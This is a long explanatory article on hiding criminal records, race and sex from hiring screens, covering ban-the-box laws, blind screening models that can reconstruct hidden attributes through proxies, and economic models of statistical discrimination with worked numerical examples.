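# Removing sensitive features from hiring screens when employers can infer them

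## What it means to remove a feature from screening

Employers choose among job applicants using partial information, such as a form, a résumé, perhaps a test score, and later an interview. They have often unfairly rejected people because of facts such as a criminal record, race or sex. One common remedy is to hide such a fact from the person who reads the applications or the computer model that ranks them. Statisticians call each item of information about an applicant a *feature*, so hiding one removes a feature from the screen.

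The best-known American example is *ban the box*, a law or policy that makes employers wait until after the application form to ask about criminal records. The name refers to the box applicants tick to admit a conviction. Vendors of hiring software do something that looks similar when they leave race and sex out of their models. In both cases, an employer or a model can often infer the missing fact from the remaining information. These inferences rest on averages, so they are wrong for many people.

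### How hiring runs, and where software sits in it

*Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* (Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order of hiring. Recruiters first screen the applications. Applicants who pass get a *callback*, a positive reply from the employer that is usually an invitation to interview. A warehouse that calls back 12 of its 150 applicants has a callback rate of 8 percent. Interviews, tests and a closer review by the hiring manager follow. The employer then makes the best candidate an offer conditional on a background check, and after the check decides whether the results warrant withdrawing the offer.

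When no rule prevents it, many employers ask much earlier. Weiss and colleagues cite estimates that 70 to 80 percent of job applications include a question about criminal records, usually near the start of the process. About a third of American adults have a record of some kind, so the timing of that question affects many people.

Software is now used at every one of these stages. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) describes tools used before anyone applies, which show job advertisements and recommend vacancies to some people rather than others. At the screen, programs extract information from résumés, score questionnaires, rate recorded video interviews and run games that supposedly measure soft skills. Later tools estimate what salary a candidate will accept. After hiring, the firm's records of performance and turnover can become training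 data for the next screening model, so the employer's past hires and ratings influence how the model scores applicants.

In February 2025 SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, surveyed 2,040 HR workers. It found that 43 percent of organizations used AI somewhere in HR, 51 percent used it for recruiting, and 44 percent used it to screen résumés. Each figure after the first seems to be a share of the previous group, which would mean that roughly one organization in ten screened résumés with AI. By December 2025 SHRM put the share of organizations using AI in recruiting at 27 percent. Among the largest organizations, 60 percent used AI in some part of HR. Large employers also receive more applications, so the share of applicants who encounter such software is probably higher than the share of organizations that use it.

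### The vocabulary

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids employers to discriminate. A warehouse may reject a man because he cannot lift the boxes, but not because he is Black. A criminal record is not a protected attribute under federal law, but it is correlated with race. Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, cite an estimate that 25 percent of the Black population of the United States has a felony conviction, compared with 6 percent of everyone else.

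A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about another feature that is hidden or not used. Fabris and colleagues give the examples of vocal timbre in a recorded interview, which can stand in for gender, and the names and languages on a résumé, which can stand in for migration background. A feature can be a proxy even if the firm collected it for another reason, such as an applicant's address, which the firm needs in order to write back.

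*Statistical discrimination* means treating a person according to beliefs about their group's average because information about the person is missing. For example, a manager who cannot see criminal records might reject a young Black man with a clean record because he thinks young Black men often have convictions. *Taste-based discrimination* means treating a group worse out of dislike, whatever is known about the person's productivity. A manager who discriminates this way would reject the same man even after seeing his clean record. The two rejections look alike from outside, and US law forbids both where race is concerned, even if the generalization is accurate. They call for different remedies because better information may change the first manager's decision but won't change the second's.

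Researchers often try to detect either kind by running a *correspondence study*, an experiment that sends employers fictitious applications differing only in chosen details and compares the callbacks. Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the box was removed there, to see whether the racial gap in callbacks changed. The method lets researchers closely control what the employer sees, but it can't measure anything after the callback because fictitious applicants can't attend interviews.

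The remaining terms come mostly from work on models. Suppose a firm trains two résumé rankers on the same past applications but deletes the sex column from one copy of the data. The ranker trained without sex, the protected attribute, is a *blind model*, and the one trained with it is an *aware model*. *Fairness through unawareness* is the rule that a model is fair if protected attributes are not among its inputs. The blind ranker is fair by this rule, regardless of how it affects women's chances. In *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, Bian and You (2025) acknowledge that the rule is simple but point out that the remaining attributes may act as proxies.

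*Reconstruction* is recovering a removed feature, fully or partly, from the features that remain. A ranker with no sex column can still pick out many of the women if their résumés mention a women's college or a maternity leave. It can do this without explicitly predicting anyone's sex, just by giving weight to the maternity leave.

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leaving an attribute out on purpose from not having it at all, a difference vendors tend to blur. A vendor that drops the sex column from training but keeps it in a separate file can compare how men and women fare, while one that never collected it has to estimate this, usually from proxies.

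*Label bias* is error, worse for one group, in the outcome a model learns to predict. If a firm's managers used to turn down good female engineers, and the firm trains its ranker on who got hired, the ranker learns to imitate the managers' decisions. Deleting the sex column doesn't change the hiring labels it learns from.

US law separates *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from *disparate impact*, using a neutral practice that hurts one group without sufficient justification. A higher pass mark for women on the warehouse's entry test would be disparate treatment. Using a lifting test to hire for a desk job would be disparate impact, since the test fails far more women than men and the job doesn't require lifting. Computer scientists often reduce disparate impact to a ratio of the groups' selection rates and treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence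 of it. If the firm calls back 20 in 100 women and 40 in 100 men, the ratio is 0.5.

### What ban-the-box laws require, and how far they have spread

Hawaii passed the first such law in 1998, and All of Us or None, a grassroots group of formerly incarcerated people and their families, took up the campaign in California in 2005. The laws vary. In *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination*, a 2026 law review article, Granik and Kulow use "ban the box" for laws that only remove the criminal record question from the application form and "fair chance" for more demanding laws, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. Weiss and colleagues instead distinguish a *screening ban*, which forbids the question until late in the hiring process, from a *use prohibition*, which forbids the employer to withdraw an offer over a record that has too little to do with the job.

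A law that only bans the question about criminal records is easy to get around. Connecticut's early law covered only the application form, so an employer could ask as soon as the applicant submitted it. New Jersey's law allowed a check any time after the first interview, and New York City's only after a conditional offer. Granik and Kulow think the timing matters for proving why an applicant was rejected. An employer who learns of a record after the interviews can choose another finalist without revealing why, whereas one who withdraws an offer the day after the background check makes the reason fairly clear.

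Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, report that only about a third of jurisdictions delay the criminal background check until the employer has made a conditional offer or chosen finalists. Jobs for which other laws require a check, such as those in childcare or policing, are exempt. Enforcement mostly depends on rejected applicants knowing the law and complaining. A survey they cite found that 21 percent of businesses in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area still asked about criminal history on their applications in 2016, in violation of the law.

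In practice, most of these laws delay when employers learn about a criminal record but do not prevent them from learning about it. Smith (2025) observes in *'Ban-the-Box' Laws Continue to Spread* that many employers wrongly assume they may never ask.

The standard count comes from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), a group that campaigns for the laws. Its guide, *Ban the Box* (Avery and Lu, 2021), listed 37 states and over 150 cities and counties. Granik and Kulow (2026) give the same totals plus the District of Columbia, but they rely on the NELP guide for much of their detail, so their count is hardly independent. The local number seems to have grown since the guide. *The Movement for Fair Chance Hiring*, a more recent NELP campaign page, reports nearly 200 cities and counties with policies for government hiring.

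Most of these policies bind public employers only. In the 2021 count, 15 states and 22 localities covered private employers. Even a "statewide" policy need not cover every public job in the state, according to CSG Justice Center's *Expanding Access to Public Employment for People with Criminal Records* (2023). So although more than four-fifths of Americans live in a jurisdiction with some such policy, according to NELP, the laws cover a much smaller share of job applications. Kaestner and Wang looked at men aged 25 to 34 without a four-year degree, a group in which criminal records are common. By 2019, 68 percent of them lived under some ban-the-box law, but only about 26 percent lived under one that applied to private employers. Congress has since added federal agencies and their contractors, which since December 2021 mostly may not ask about criminal records before a conditional offer.

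### Hiding a fact about the person, hiding the group

Ban the box and the blind model remove different kinds of things, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

Ban the box hides a fact about the individual, but race stays visible through a name on the form or a face at the interview, and serves as a proxy for the record. When the form asks about felony convictions and applicants answer truthfully, the employer knows who has one, and race adds no information on that point. Without the question, an employer who knows only the national rates that Agan and Starr cite would put the chance of a conviction at 25 percent for a Black applicant and 6 percent for anyone else. The estimate for a Black applicant with a clean record rises from 0 to 25 percent, while the estimate for one with a conviction falls from 100 to 25 percent. Real employers may have beliefs far from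 the true rates, and they see more than race, such as a gap in employment that may suggest a prison term, but hiding the individual's record still gives group membership more weight.

A blind model isn't given an applicant's race or sex, but it keeps all the individual facts, and schools, addresses and the wording of a résumé can serve as proxies for the group. Ban the box hides an individual fact, the conviction record, so employers may rely on a group average instead. A blind model still has the individual records, so it has no such gap to fill. But its proxies may bring back a group difference that the deletion was supposed to remove, especially where the training labels reflect past prejudice. The two policies may also harm different people. Ban the box puts at risk members of a group with a high conviction rate who have no conviction themselves, while a blind model puts at risk anyone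 with features associated with the disadvantaged group, which can include a man who took a career break to raise children.

Under ban the box, race can be a proxy for the hidden criminal record, whereas race is the attribute hidden from a blind ranker. Evidence that employers rely more on race when they can't see records therefore does not directly show how removing race affects a ranker, and a harmless blind ranker would not show that ban the box is harmless. Employers also usually learn the record at the background check, while a blind ranker never receives race. In a city that has banned the box, a blind ranker receives neither race nor record, and a feature such as an address may stand in for both.

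People take three positions on these measures. Some, including NELP, would hide the feature so that employers weigh a person's qualifications before seeing the fact that might end the application. Others would give employers more information, reasoning that a manager who can see an applicant's actual record, or good evidence of how the person will do the job, has less reason to judge by group. A third group, mostly in the debate about models, would keep the protected attribute in the data and correct for it, because a skew against women is hard to find or offset without knowing which applicants are women. The same person can take different positions on different facts, and might hide criminal records until the offer while keeping sex in the data behind a ranking model.

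## The case for hiding the feature

Campaigners for ban the box point out that many employers reject applicants who tick the criminal-record box before reading about their experience or meeting them. The aim, according to NELP's *A Key Fair-Chance Hiring Best Practice*, is for employers to assess these applicants "on their merits" instead of on stereotypes about people with records.

### What a record costs an applicant

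People with criminal records work less and earn less than others, but the record may not be the reason. Many of them also grew up in poor neighborhoods and left school early. To separate the two explanations, the sociologist Devah Pager sent four men to apply for real entry-level jobs in Milwaukee (*The Mark of a Criminal Record*, 2003). Two were Black and two were white, and each was paired with the man of his own race, who was similar in age and appearance. In each pair, one man presented a criminal record and the other did not.

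Employers called back 34 percent of the white applicants without a record and 17 percent of those with one. For Black applicants, the figures were 14 percent and 5 percent. A record halved a white man's chances of a callback and cut a Black man's by 64 percent. Since the paired applicants were otherwise alike, this is good evidence that the record caused the lower callback rates.

The comparison between races is less tightly controlled because it is between two different pairs of men. Still, white applicants with a record did slightly better than Black applicants without one. Campaigners cite both results. The first suggests that hiding the record should raise callbacks, and the second that employers were turning away Black men with clean records long before most of these laws existed.

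Defenders of the laws also argue that the box gives employers bad information. Granik and Kulow cite a 2009 study by the criminologists Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura, who analyzed the histories of 88,000 people first arrested in New York State in 1980. Among those arrested at 18 for burglary, the risk of another arrest fell to the level of other people their age after 3.8 years. For robbery it took 7.7 years. When the box covers convictions of any age, an applicant with a burglary conviction from twenty years ago gives the same answer as one with a conviction from last month. *Beyond the record* (2026) describes psychological research suggesting that employers overestimate the risk and give too little weight to the age of the offense.

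This is a better argument against the usual question than for hiding every record, because an employer who asked only about the past eight years would avoid most of the error. Campaigners want the delay to cover recent convictions too, and their argument for that relies on a claim about how people make decisions.

### A foot in the door

Advocates often quote the lawyer Margaret Colgate Love, who wrote that "rejection is harder once a personal relationship has been formed." *Paying Their Debt to Society* (Love 2011) tells the story of Darrell Langdon, a Chicago man whose felony conviction barred him from a job he had done well for many years. An Illinois law eventually helped him overcome the bar. Because he needed the law's help, his case is better evidence that a person's work should be weighed against an old conviction than that meeting an applicant changes an employer's mind.

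The argument for delay is that a conviction counts for less once the employer has met the applicant. At the first screen, a recruiter knows almost nothing about the applicant, so a conviction outweighs everything else on the form. After an interview, the recruiter has other facts to weigh against it and perhaps some liking for the person. By the time of a conditional offer, the employer has chosen the applicant over the others and would have to go back to them if it withdrew the offer. Granik and Kulow add that several people often share the final decision, including some who never met the applicant. Goodwill from the interview may not help if those people learn of the record before the offer, so Granik and Kulow, like NELP, want the delay to last until the offer.

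There is some evidence that personal contact with employers matters. Pager (2009), in *Sequencing Disadvantage*, concluded that building rapport with the employer is important for finding work. But applicants with records and minority applicants had more difficulty building rapport, and employers' reluctance to discuss the record seemed to hurt Black applicants with records most. So personal contact may help least where the penalty is largest.

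The first direct evidence on what happens between the callback and the offer is discouraging. Weiss and colleagues studied the University of Texas Medical Branch, which in 2014 removed the criminal record question from its application and barred interviewers from asking about records. The change had little or no association with the rate at which people with records got through interviews and received offers. The study covered a single employer with an unusually educated applicant pool, and it had no comparison group because the policy applied to everyone at once.

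Advocates also expect the laws to change what applicants do. Emsellem and Avery, two NELP staff members writing in 2016, point out that the question discourages people with records from applying. A law can only undo that if people know about it. For *The Limits of Ban-the-Box Legislation* (2022), Herring and Smith surveyed 351 people on probation in the San Francisco Bay Area, and only a fifth had heard of ban the box. Of those who first learned of it from the survey, 47 percent said they would probably put more energy into looking for work. Of those who already knew, 21 percent said they had done so.

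### Rules that people can check

A recruiter who doesn't know about a conviction can't reject someone for it, at least not directly. If employers can see the record but are forbidden to use it unfairly, enforcing the rule requires proving why a particular applicant was rejected. A ban on asking is easier to enforce, because a copy of the application form is enough to prove that it contains a forbidden question.

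New York City's Fair Chance Act, in force since October 2015, takes advantage of this. According to the New York City Commission on Human Rights, it is illegal for most employers to ask about criminal history before a conditional offer, whether or not they then reject the applicant. Putting "background check required" in a job advertisement is also a violation.

Weiss and colleagues note that interviews are harder to police because they leave no document. Even when a rule is easy to check, someone still has to check it. In Herring and Smith's survey, 63 percent of participants had recently come across the box, and 53 percent said an interviewer had asked about their record. Some of these incidents may predate California's 2018 statewide law, but not all of them do. One man told the researchers that an employer was still using old forms with the box, and ended the interview when he explained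 why he had been in prison.

The delay also helps applicants enforce the law themselves, because an offer withdrawn after a background check is stronger evidence that the record was the reason than getting no reply to an application. In New York City the employer must also give the applicant a copy of its inquiry and its analysis of the record. NELP's *Fair-Chance Hiring* (2015) recommends also letting the applicant dispute both the accuracy of the record and the employer's reasons.

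Complaints to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, support this part of the case. A 2026 legal analysis found that policies delaying questions about criminal records led to significantly more complaints that employers had improperly used those records in hiring, and to more successful ones. The increase in complaints could mean only that the campaign for these policies had made people aware of their rights, but the increase in successful complaints suggests that applicants also had better evidence. This doesn't show that more of them got jobs.

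Many people never file a complaint. In Herring and Smith's survey, 53 percent of those who had applied for jobs in the past five years said an employer had withdrawn an offer after a background check. Employers often didn't provide a copy of the report, and some gave vague explanations, such as that they had decided to go in a different direction. One man who had told an employer she was breaking the law said, "There's nobody enforcing it."

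### If employers use race instead

The main objection to ban the box is that employers who can't see criminal records will guess at them from race, and reject Black applicants who have none. NELP's fullest reply, *Racial Profiling in Hiring* (Emsellem and Avery 2016), came after two studies reported that this was happening. It disputes how much those studies show, and also makes an argument of principle that would hold even if the studies were right.

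Emsellem and Avery begin with the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute against job discrimination, forbids employers to use race to guess whether an applicant has a criminal record. Victoria Lipnic, a Republican appointee to the EEOC, testified in 2012 that an employer who does this "is patently violating federal civil rights law". If a warehouse manager stops calling Black applicants once the box disappears, Emsellem and Avery think critics should blame the manager rather than the reform. Their remedy is to enforce Title VII against the manager and keep the box off the form.

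On this view, repeal would also be unfair. Bringing back the question would let a Black applicant with a clean record show that he has one, but he would have to do so to get the consideration that the law already owes him. People with records would lose whatever the reform had given them. NELP's *Banning the Box even when Background Checks Required by Law* quotes the late economist Bill Spriggs, who thought that calling employers' use of race to guess at records "statistical discrimination" was a polite way of excusing racism.

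The law professor Noah Zatz, whom Emsellem and Avery also quote, argued more carefully that the best policy would be both to ban the box and to stop employers from racial profiling. He called the case against ban the box "a reluctant concession to our collective unwillingness to fight discrimination vigorously". That description is fair, but it doesn't settle what to do where the unwillingness persists.

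Enforcement is harder here than NELP suggests. Delaying the question gives useful evidence to an applicant with a record who loses an offer, but the objection is about the Black applicant with a clean record who never gets a callback, and he gets no evidence. Emsellem and Avery offer some evidence that employers respond to official pressure. In 2012 the EEOC issued guidance telling employers to consider the age of an offense and its relevance to the job. In surveys by a background-check company, the share of employers saying they followed it rose from 32 percent to 88 percent in about a year. But these are employers' own reports, and they cover how employers treat records they can see, not how they treat race when the record is missing.

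Correspondence studies may be a better tool. An agency could run one on an employer and act on any racial gap in callbacks without waiting for a victim to complain. Such studies have become much cheaper, and researchers and others have sent out almost a million fake résumés in the past twenty years. The legal analysis of EEOC complaints proposes agency-run studies to limit the harm that ban the box might do, but warns that recruiters would have to sort through more fake applications.

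### Hiding race and sex

Advocates of anonymous applications apply the same reasoning to group membership. They would also remove the name, photograph and date of birth from the form, which leaves the recruiter much less to guess race from before the interview. Supporters of both measures can therefore answer the objection about racial guessing by hiding more. Trials of anonymous applications have tested how well this works.

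Other people hold that a fair decision must ignore race, whatever the results. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions, "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." On this principle, an employer who gives an applicant extra points for being Black wrongs the other applicants, even if the points only offset a bias elsewhere in the process.

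Software vendors have more practical reasons for leaving out protected attributes. A model that uses sex as an input can give two applicants with identical résumés different scores because one is a woman. That looks like disparate treatment, and the evidence is in the vendor's own files. If the model leaves sex out, the vendor's lawyer can simply say that it does not use sex as an input. Anyone can check this by reading the list of inputs, without seeing any applicant's data.

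A promise about results is harder to keep. The vendor would have to choose a measure of fairness, ask applicants for their race and explain why it wanted to know, and check the results again for each customer, because each customer attracts different applicants. Leaving out the column avoids all of that and lets one product serve every customer.

Removing the sex column also gives a stricter guarantee than ban the box can, because a model without the column can't put a weight on sex, while a recruiter may still learn of a conviction from gossip or a web search. But the guarantee covers only the column, and a vendor whose blind ranker rejects too many women can still face a disparate impact claim. The blind model's legal appeal is therefore strongest against claims of disparate treatment, and it is little evidence of how women fare.

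### What would have to be true

Ban the box helps people with records only if the early question keeps them from jobs they would otherwise get. Pager's experiment shows that a record reduces callbacks. But an employer who calls people back and then withdraws every offer after the background check has only postponed the rejection, which leaves the applicant somewhat worse off. One man Herring and Smith interviewed had been through this three times and said, "I'd rather they know from the start." Ban the box should therefore be judged by whether more people with records end up employed.

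Some supporters also say that hiding criminal records can reduce racial inequality among applicants. Agan and Starr quote Minnesota's human rights department describing its law this way. Black applicants are more likely to have records, so hiding records should help them more. That holds only if employers don't make up for the missing record by relying more on race. If they do, the racial gap in callbacks could widen.

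NELP's argument of principle doesn't depend on employers behaving well, but its remedy works only if agencies catch those that don't. If agencies rarely do, employers are still to blame, but Black applicants with clean records are harmed.

The case for blind models depends on proxies not reproducing the difference between groups and on training labels being free of past prejudice. These conditions matter a great deal when a vendor tells customers that its ranker is fair to women because it has never seen their sex, but they don't matter to someone who objects to any use of race on principle.

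## The case that hiding a record shifts the cost onto the group

Many economists worry that employers who can't see whether applicants have criminal records will guess based on race, which would hurt Black applicants without records.

This argument draws on economic models from the early 1970s, built to explain why an employer with no dislike of Black workers or women might still treat them worse. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, compared such an employer to a traveler in a strange town who always eats outside the hotel because he expects hotel food to be worse. He will sometimes miss a good dinner, but finding out about every restaurant would take more effort than it is worth. An employer who thinks Black applicants are less qualified on average, and who finds it expensive to learn about each one, may use skin color in the same way.

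### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse has many openings. An applicant without a record is worth 10 to the warehouse, and an applicant with one is worth 2. Filling a job through an agency is worth 8, so the warehouse interviews only applicants whose expected value is at least 8. If the form asks about convictions and people answer truthfully, the warehouse interviews all applicants without a record, whatever their group, and nobody else.

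Without the question about records, the warehouse judges applicants by their group's average. In a group where 10 percent of applicants have records, the average applicant is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so the warehouse calls everyone. In a group where 30 percent have records, the average is 7.6, so it calls no one.

With 100 applicants from each group, hiding records raises callbacks from 90 to 100 in the first group and cuts them from 70 to 0 in the second. The 70 clean applicants in the second group lose their callbacks, while the 30 with records lose nothing because the warehouse wasn't calling them before. Only the ten people with records in the first group gain. The warehouse loses too, since it used to make a surplus of 2 over the agency on each clean applicant and now makes an average of 1.2 on each applicant in the first group.

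If 20 percent of applicants have records, however, the average is 8.4, so the warehouse calls all 100 applicants instead of 80. The 20 applicants with records gain, those without records lose nothing, and the warehouse bears the cost. The same model can therefore produce the outcome campaigners want.

In general, let a clean applicant be worth V, an applicant with a record R, and the alternative K, and let λ be the share of the group with records. With records hidden, the employer calls the group if

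(1 − λ)V + λR ≥ K, which is the same as λ ≤ (V − K) / (V − R).

In the warehouse the cutoff is 2/8, or 25 percent. Hiding the record helps people with records in groups below the cutoff and hurts people without records in groups above it. The cutoff would rise to 50 percent if the employer minded records less, so that R was 6, or if the agency were worth only 6. So the model predicts the most harm where employers are very wary of records and can easily hire other people.

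Actual conviction rates differ enough for this to matter. *Crime, policy, and prejudice* (Autor, 2025), a set of MIT lecture slides, reproduces an estimate that 33 percent of Black men had a felony conviction in 2010, compared with about 13 percent of all men. Those rates fall on either side of the warehouse's cutoff, but the warehouse's numbers are invented, and a real employer would care about the rate among its applicants.

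In practice, the cutoff would also be less abrupt. An applicant with better experience might be worth 13 with a clean record and 5 without one. Even in the group where 30 percent have records, his expected value is 10.6, so he still gets a call. The applicants without records who are most at risk are those with little else on their résumés, including many young men applying for entry-level work.

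If race were hidden as well, the warehouse would see 200 applicants with an average record rate of 20 percent and would call them all. Phelps mentions a real case of hiding the group, in which the Boston Symphony Orchestra auditioned musicians behind an opaque screen. The warehouse example supports anonymous applications, but only if nothing on the form reveals the group and the whole pool's average record rate meets the employer's cutoff. If the overall rate were 30 percent, the warehouse would call no one.

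### Why a delay can be enough

Employers still have a reason to guess who has a record under ban the box, even though they can check later. As Agan and Starr point out, the theory only requires that the information be costly to get, and an employer who waits for the check pays for interviews that end in rejection.

Employers complain about this cost. *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) quotes a lawyer for the National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business lobby, who said of its members, "They need to send somebody in there to hang the drywall tomorrow."

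In Autor's model, let c be the cost of taking one applicant as far as the check. If 30 percent of a group have records, the employer must go through 1/0.7, or about 1.4, applicants to find one without, so hiring someone without a record is worth 10 − c/0.7. The employer compares this with hiring from the group unchecked, which is worth 7.6, and using the agency, which is worth 8, and picks the best option. Doing this for each group gives the following results.

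| Share of group with a record | Whom the warehouse hires if the form asks | If a late check costs 1 | If a late check costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Clean applicants | Everyone, unchecked | Everyone, unchecked |
| 20% | Clean applicants | Clean applicants, after a check | Everyone, unchecked |
| 30% | Clean applicants | Clean applicants, after a check | No one |

When a late check is cheap, the employer hires the same people from the 20 and 30 percent groups as before but pays more to find them. When it is expensive, the employer stops checking and hires everyone from the 20 percent group and nobody from the 30 percent group. Autor calls hiring everyone the policy's success and hiring no one its backfire, and says the backfire is realistic but by no means certain.

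Success depends on employers giving up background checks, which seems optimistic, given how often they make offers conditional on one. Supporters of the laws are instead counting on employers to think better of people with records after meeting them. The model leaves this out, because a person with a record is worth 2 both before and after the interview. Doleac and Hansen accept that some people with records are more ready for work than some people without, and that an interview might let them show it. But they object that ban the box does nothing to make people with records more ready for work on average, so employers still have a reason to avoid interviewing them.

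### When the other evidence is weak

Employers usually have some other evidence about an applicant, such as a test score or a reference, and it is never perfectly reliable. Phelps's model covers this case, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated it more simply. Each applicant has a true productivity q, which the employer can't see. The employer sees a signal s, which is q plus random noise, and the applicant's group g. If q and the noise both follow bell curves, the employer's best estimate is

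E(q | s, g) = (1 − γ)μ + γs, where γ = var(q) / (var(q) + var(noise)).

Here μ is the average productivity of group g, and var means variance, a measure of spread. γ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how reliable the signal is. Both μ and γ can differ between groups. If the signal has no noise, γ is 1 and the group average drops out of the estimate. A useless signal makes γ 0, so the employer's estimate for everyone in the group is the group's average.

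Suppose two applicants both score 80 on a test, one from a group that averages 60 and the other from a group that averages 50. If productivity has a variance of 100 in both groups and the noise has a variance of 25, then γ is 0.8 and the employer's estimates are 76 and 74. If the noise variance rises to 100, γ falls to 0.5 and the estimates become 70 and 65. The gap between the estimates grows from 2 to 5 even though the applicants haven't changed. For applicants with equal scores, the gap is always (1 − γ) times the difference between the group averages.

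Removing a useful fact, such as a criminal record, has much the same effect as adding noise. The employer knows less about each applicant, so it puts more weight on the group's average.

A group can also do badly when its average equals another group's but employers can judge its members less accurately. Aigner and Cain thought this was the more realistic case, and cited research in which college-entrance scores predicted grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. If both groups average 60, with γ at 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second, a score of 80 leads to estimates of 76 and 70, and a score of 40 to estimates of 44 and 50. This hurts strong applicants from the second group and helps weak ones. An employer who hires only people with an estimate of at least 70 will accept a score of 72.5 from the first group but require 80 from the second.

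The disadvantage grows with competition for jobs. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a proof by Cornell and Welch that, as the number of candidates per job rises, the probability that every job goes to the group employers can judge more accurately approaches one. The candidates who look most qualified come from that group. Ban the box may make this worse for applicants without references or much work history, because it hides a clean record, which may be the strongest evidence they can offer.

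Aigner and Cain did not think these models explained much of the discrimination in the labor market. They considered whether employers who dislike uncertainty might pay a group less when its members' ability is harder to judge, and decided the effect was probably too small to explain the actual pay gaps. Large firms can tolerate a few bad hires, and a large enough pay penalty would encourage someone to design better tests.

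They also disagreed with Phelps about what counts as discrimination. They held that paying two people with the same test score differently was not economic discrimination if the pay matched expected productivity. Phelps ended his paper with the remark that "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical," which is probably true for the applicant with a clean record whom the warehouse stops calling.

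### Expectations that confirm themselves

The models so far take group differences as given, but in Arrow (1971), *The Theory of Discrimination*, employers' beliefs can create them. In Fang and Moro's version, an employer pays to test every worker it hires for a skilled job, and pays wages only to those who pass. Competition drives its profit to zero, so the wage is what a skilled worker produces minus the testing cost per worker who passes. If a skilled worker produces 30 and a test costs 6, the wage is 30 − 6/0.6 = 20 in a group where 60 percent pass, and 30 − 6/0.3 = 10 in a group where 30 percent pass. The lower wage gives members of the second group less reason to acquire the skill, which can keep their pass rate low.

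Coate and Loury developed this idea in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). They assumed equal pay for the same job, since unequal pay is illegal and fairly easy to detect, and looked at who gets the better jobs. In their model, workers decide whether to train before they meet an employer. The employer sees only a test result, not whether a worker has trained, and sets each group's pass mark based on the share of that group it expects to have trained.

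In a simplified case, the job is worth 10 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A trained worker gets a clear pass 30 percent of the time and an unclear result 70 percent of the time. An untrained worker gets an unclear result 30 percent of the time and a clear fail 70 percent of the time. The employer accepts an unclear result only if the person is at least 60 percent likely to be trained.

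If the employer expects 70 percent of a group to be trained, a member with an unclear result has an 84 percent chance of being trained, so the employer hires them. The employer therefore hires every trained member and 30 percent of the untrained. Training raises a person's chance of being hired by 70 percentage points, which is worth 7, so the 70 percent of people whose training costs less than 7 will train.

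If the employer expects only 30 percent of a group to be trained, it estimates a 50 percent chance that a member with an unclear result is trained, and it rejects them. Trained members get the job 30 percent of the time and untrained members never do. Training is now worth only 3, so 30 percent of people train.

The employer's beliefs about both groups are correct, although the groups started out identical. Coate and Loury point out that the trap can hold without employers mistaking the second group's worse results for lower ability. Even an employer who understood the problem couldn't solve it alone, because workers don't know which employer they will meet, so one firm's lower pass mark gives them almost no extra reason to train. In the model, requiring a single pass mark for both groups would work, but a regulator could enforce it only by seeing everything the employer sees.

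The model applies less naturally to criminal records, since few people consider callback rates when deciding whether to commit a crime, than to choices such as whether to finish a course or keep applying for jobs. If employers stop calling young Black men after the box disappears, a young Black man with a clean record has less reason to do either, and employers may later take his thinner résumé as support for their belief. A short-term loss of callbacks could therefore have longer effects, though the model implies only that this is possible.

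### When employers' beliefs are wrong

The warehouse knew the true rate of records in each group, but real employers may not. Suppose 20 percent of a group have records but the manager believes 30 percent do. The true average is 8.4, so she would gain by calling everyone, but she thinks it is 7.6 and calls no one. Misjudging the value of people with records can have the same effect. If she knows the rate is 20 percent but thinks a person with a record costs the firm 1 instead of bringing in 2, she estimates the average at 7.8 and again calls no one.

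An employer's mistaken belief about a group's conviction rate does no harm while the application form asks about convictions, because she can see each applicant's answer. When the record is hidden, she relies on that belief instead. Ban the box can therefore hurt a group that it would help if employers knew the true rate.

Economists have disagreed about how long such mistakes can last. Aigner and Cain thought competition would correct them, since a firm that underrates Black workers loses good workers to firms that don't. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) argues that employers often get too little feedback to learn. A manager who never calls anyone from a group won't find out how many of its members have clean records. Stereotypes can also start from ordinary errors of judgment, and an employer who believes one tends to interpret new evidence to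 fit it.

Bohren and colleagues ran a hiring experiment to show how easily researchers can mistake false beliefs for dislike. People playing employers looked at profiles of 20 workers who had answered a set of questions, and said how much they would pay to hire each one. The profiles gave country, gender, age and trivia such as favorite drinks, but not the workers' scores. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. When asked, the employers said they expected Americans to do much worse. Without that answer, a researcher comparing offers with scores would normally conclude that the employers disliked Americans. After learning the true averages, the employers changed their offers to another ten workers in the direction that corrected the error.

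Telling employers a group's true rate of criminal records, instead of hiding individual records, helps applicants only if employers have been overestimating that rate. If 30 percent of a group have records, a warehouse manager who knows the exact rate still calls no one from it. An applicant from that group who has no record needs the employer to know something about him in particular.

Bill Spriggs, the economist NELP quotes on the subject, objected to the theory more broadly. According to the news site Quartz, he thought it largely ignored history, as if employers had formed their beliefs "out of the clear blue sky". This is a fair criticism of the warehouse example, which assumes the record rates. It is less fair to Phelps, who suggested that employers' beliefs might come from their past experience of hiring Black workers on worse terms, or from knowing that society had treated them badly.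 In Arrow's model and in Coate and Loury's, employers' treatment of a group can itself produce the difference that seems to justify that treatment.

### What the theory predicts

In the models, hiding records narrows the racial gap when every group falls below the cutoff, so a study that found no widening would not refute the models. They make more specific predictions about where the harm would appear and who would suffer it.

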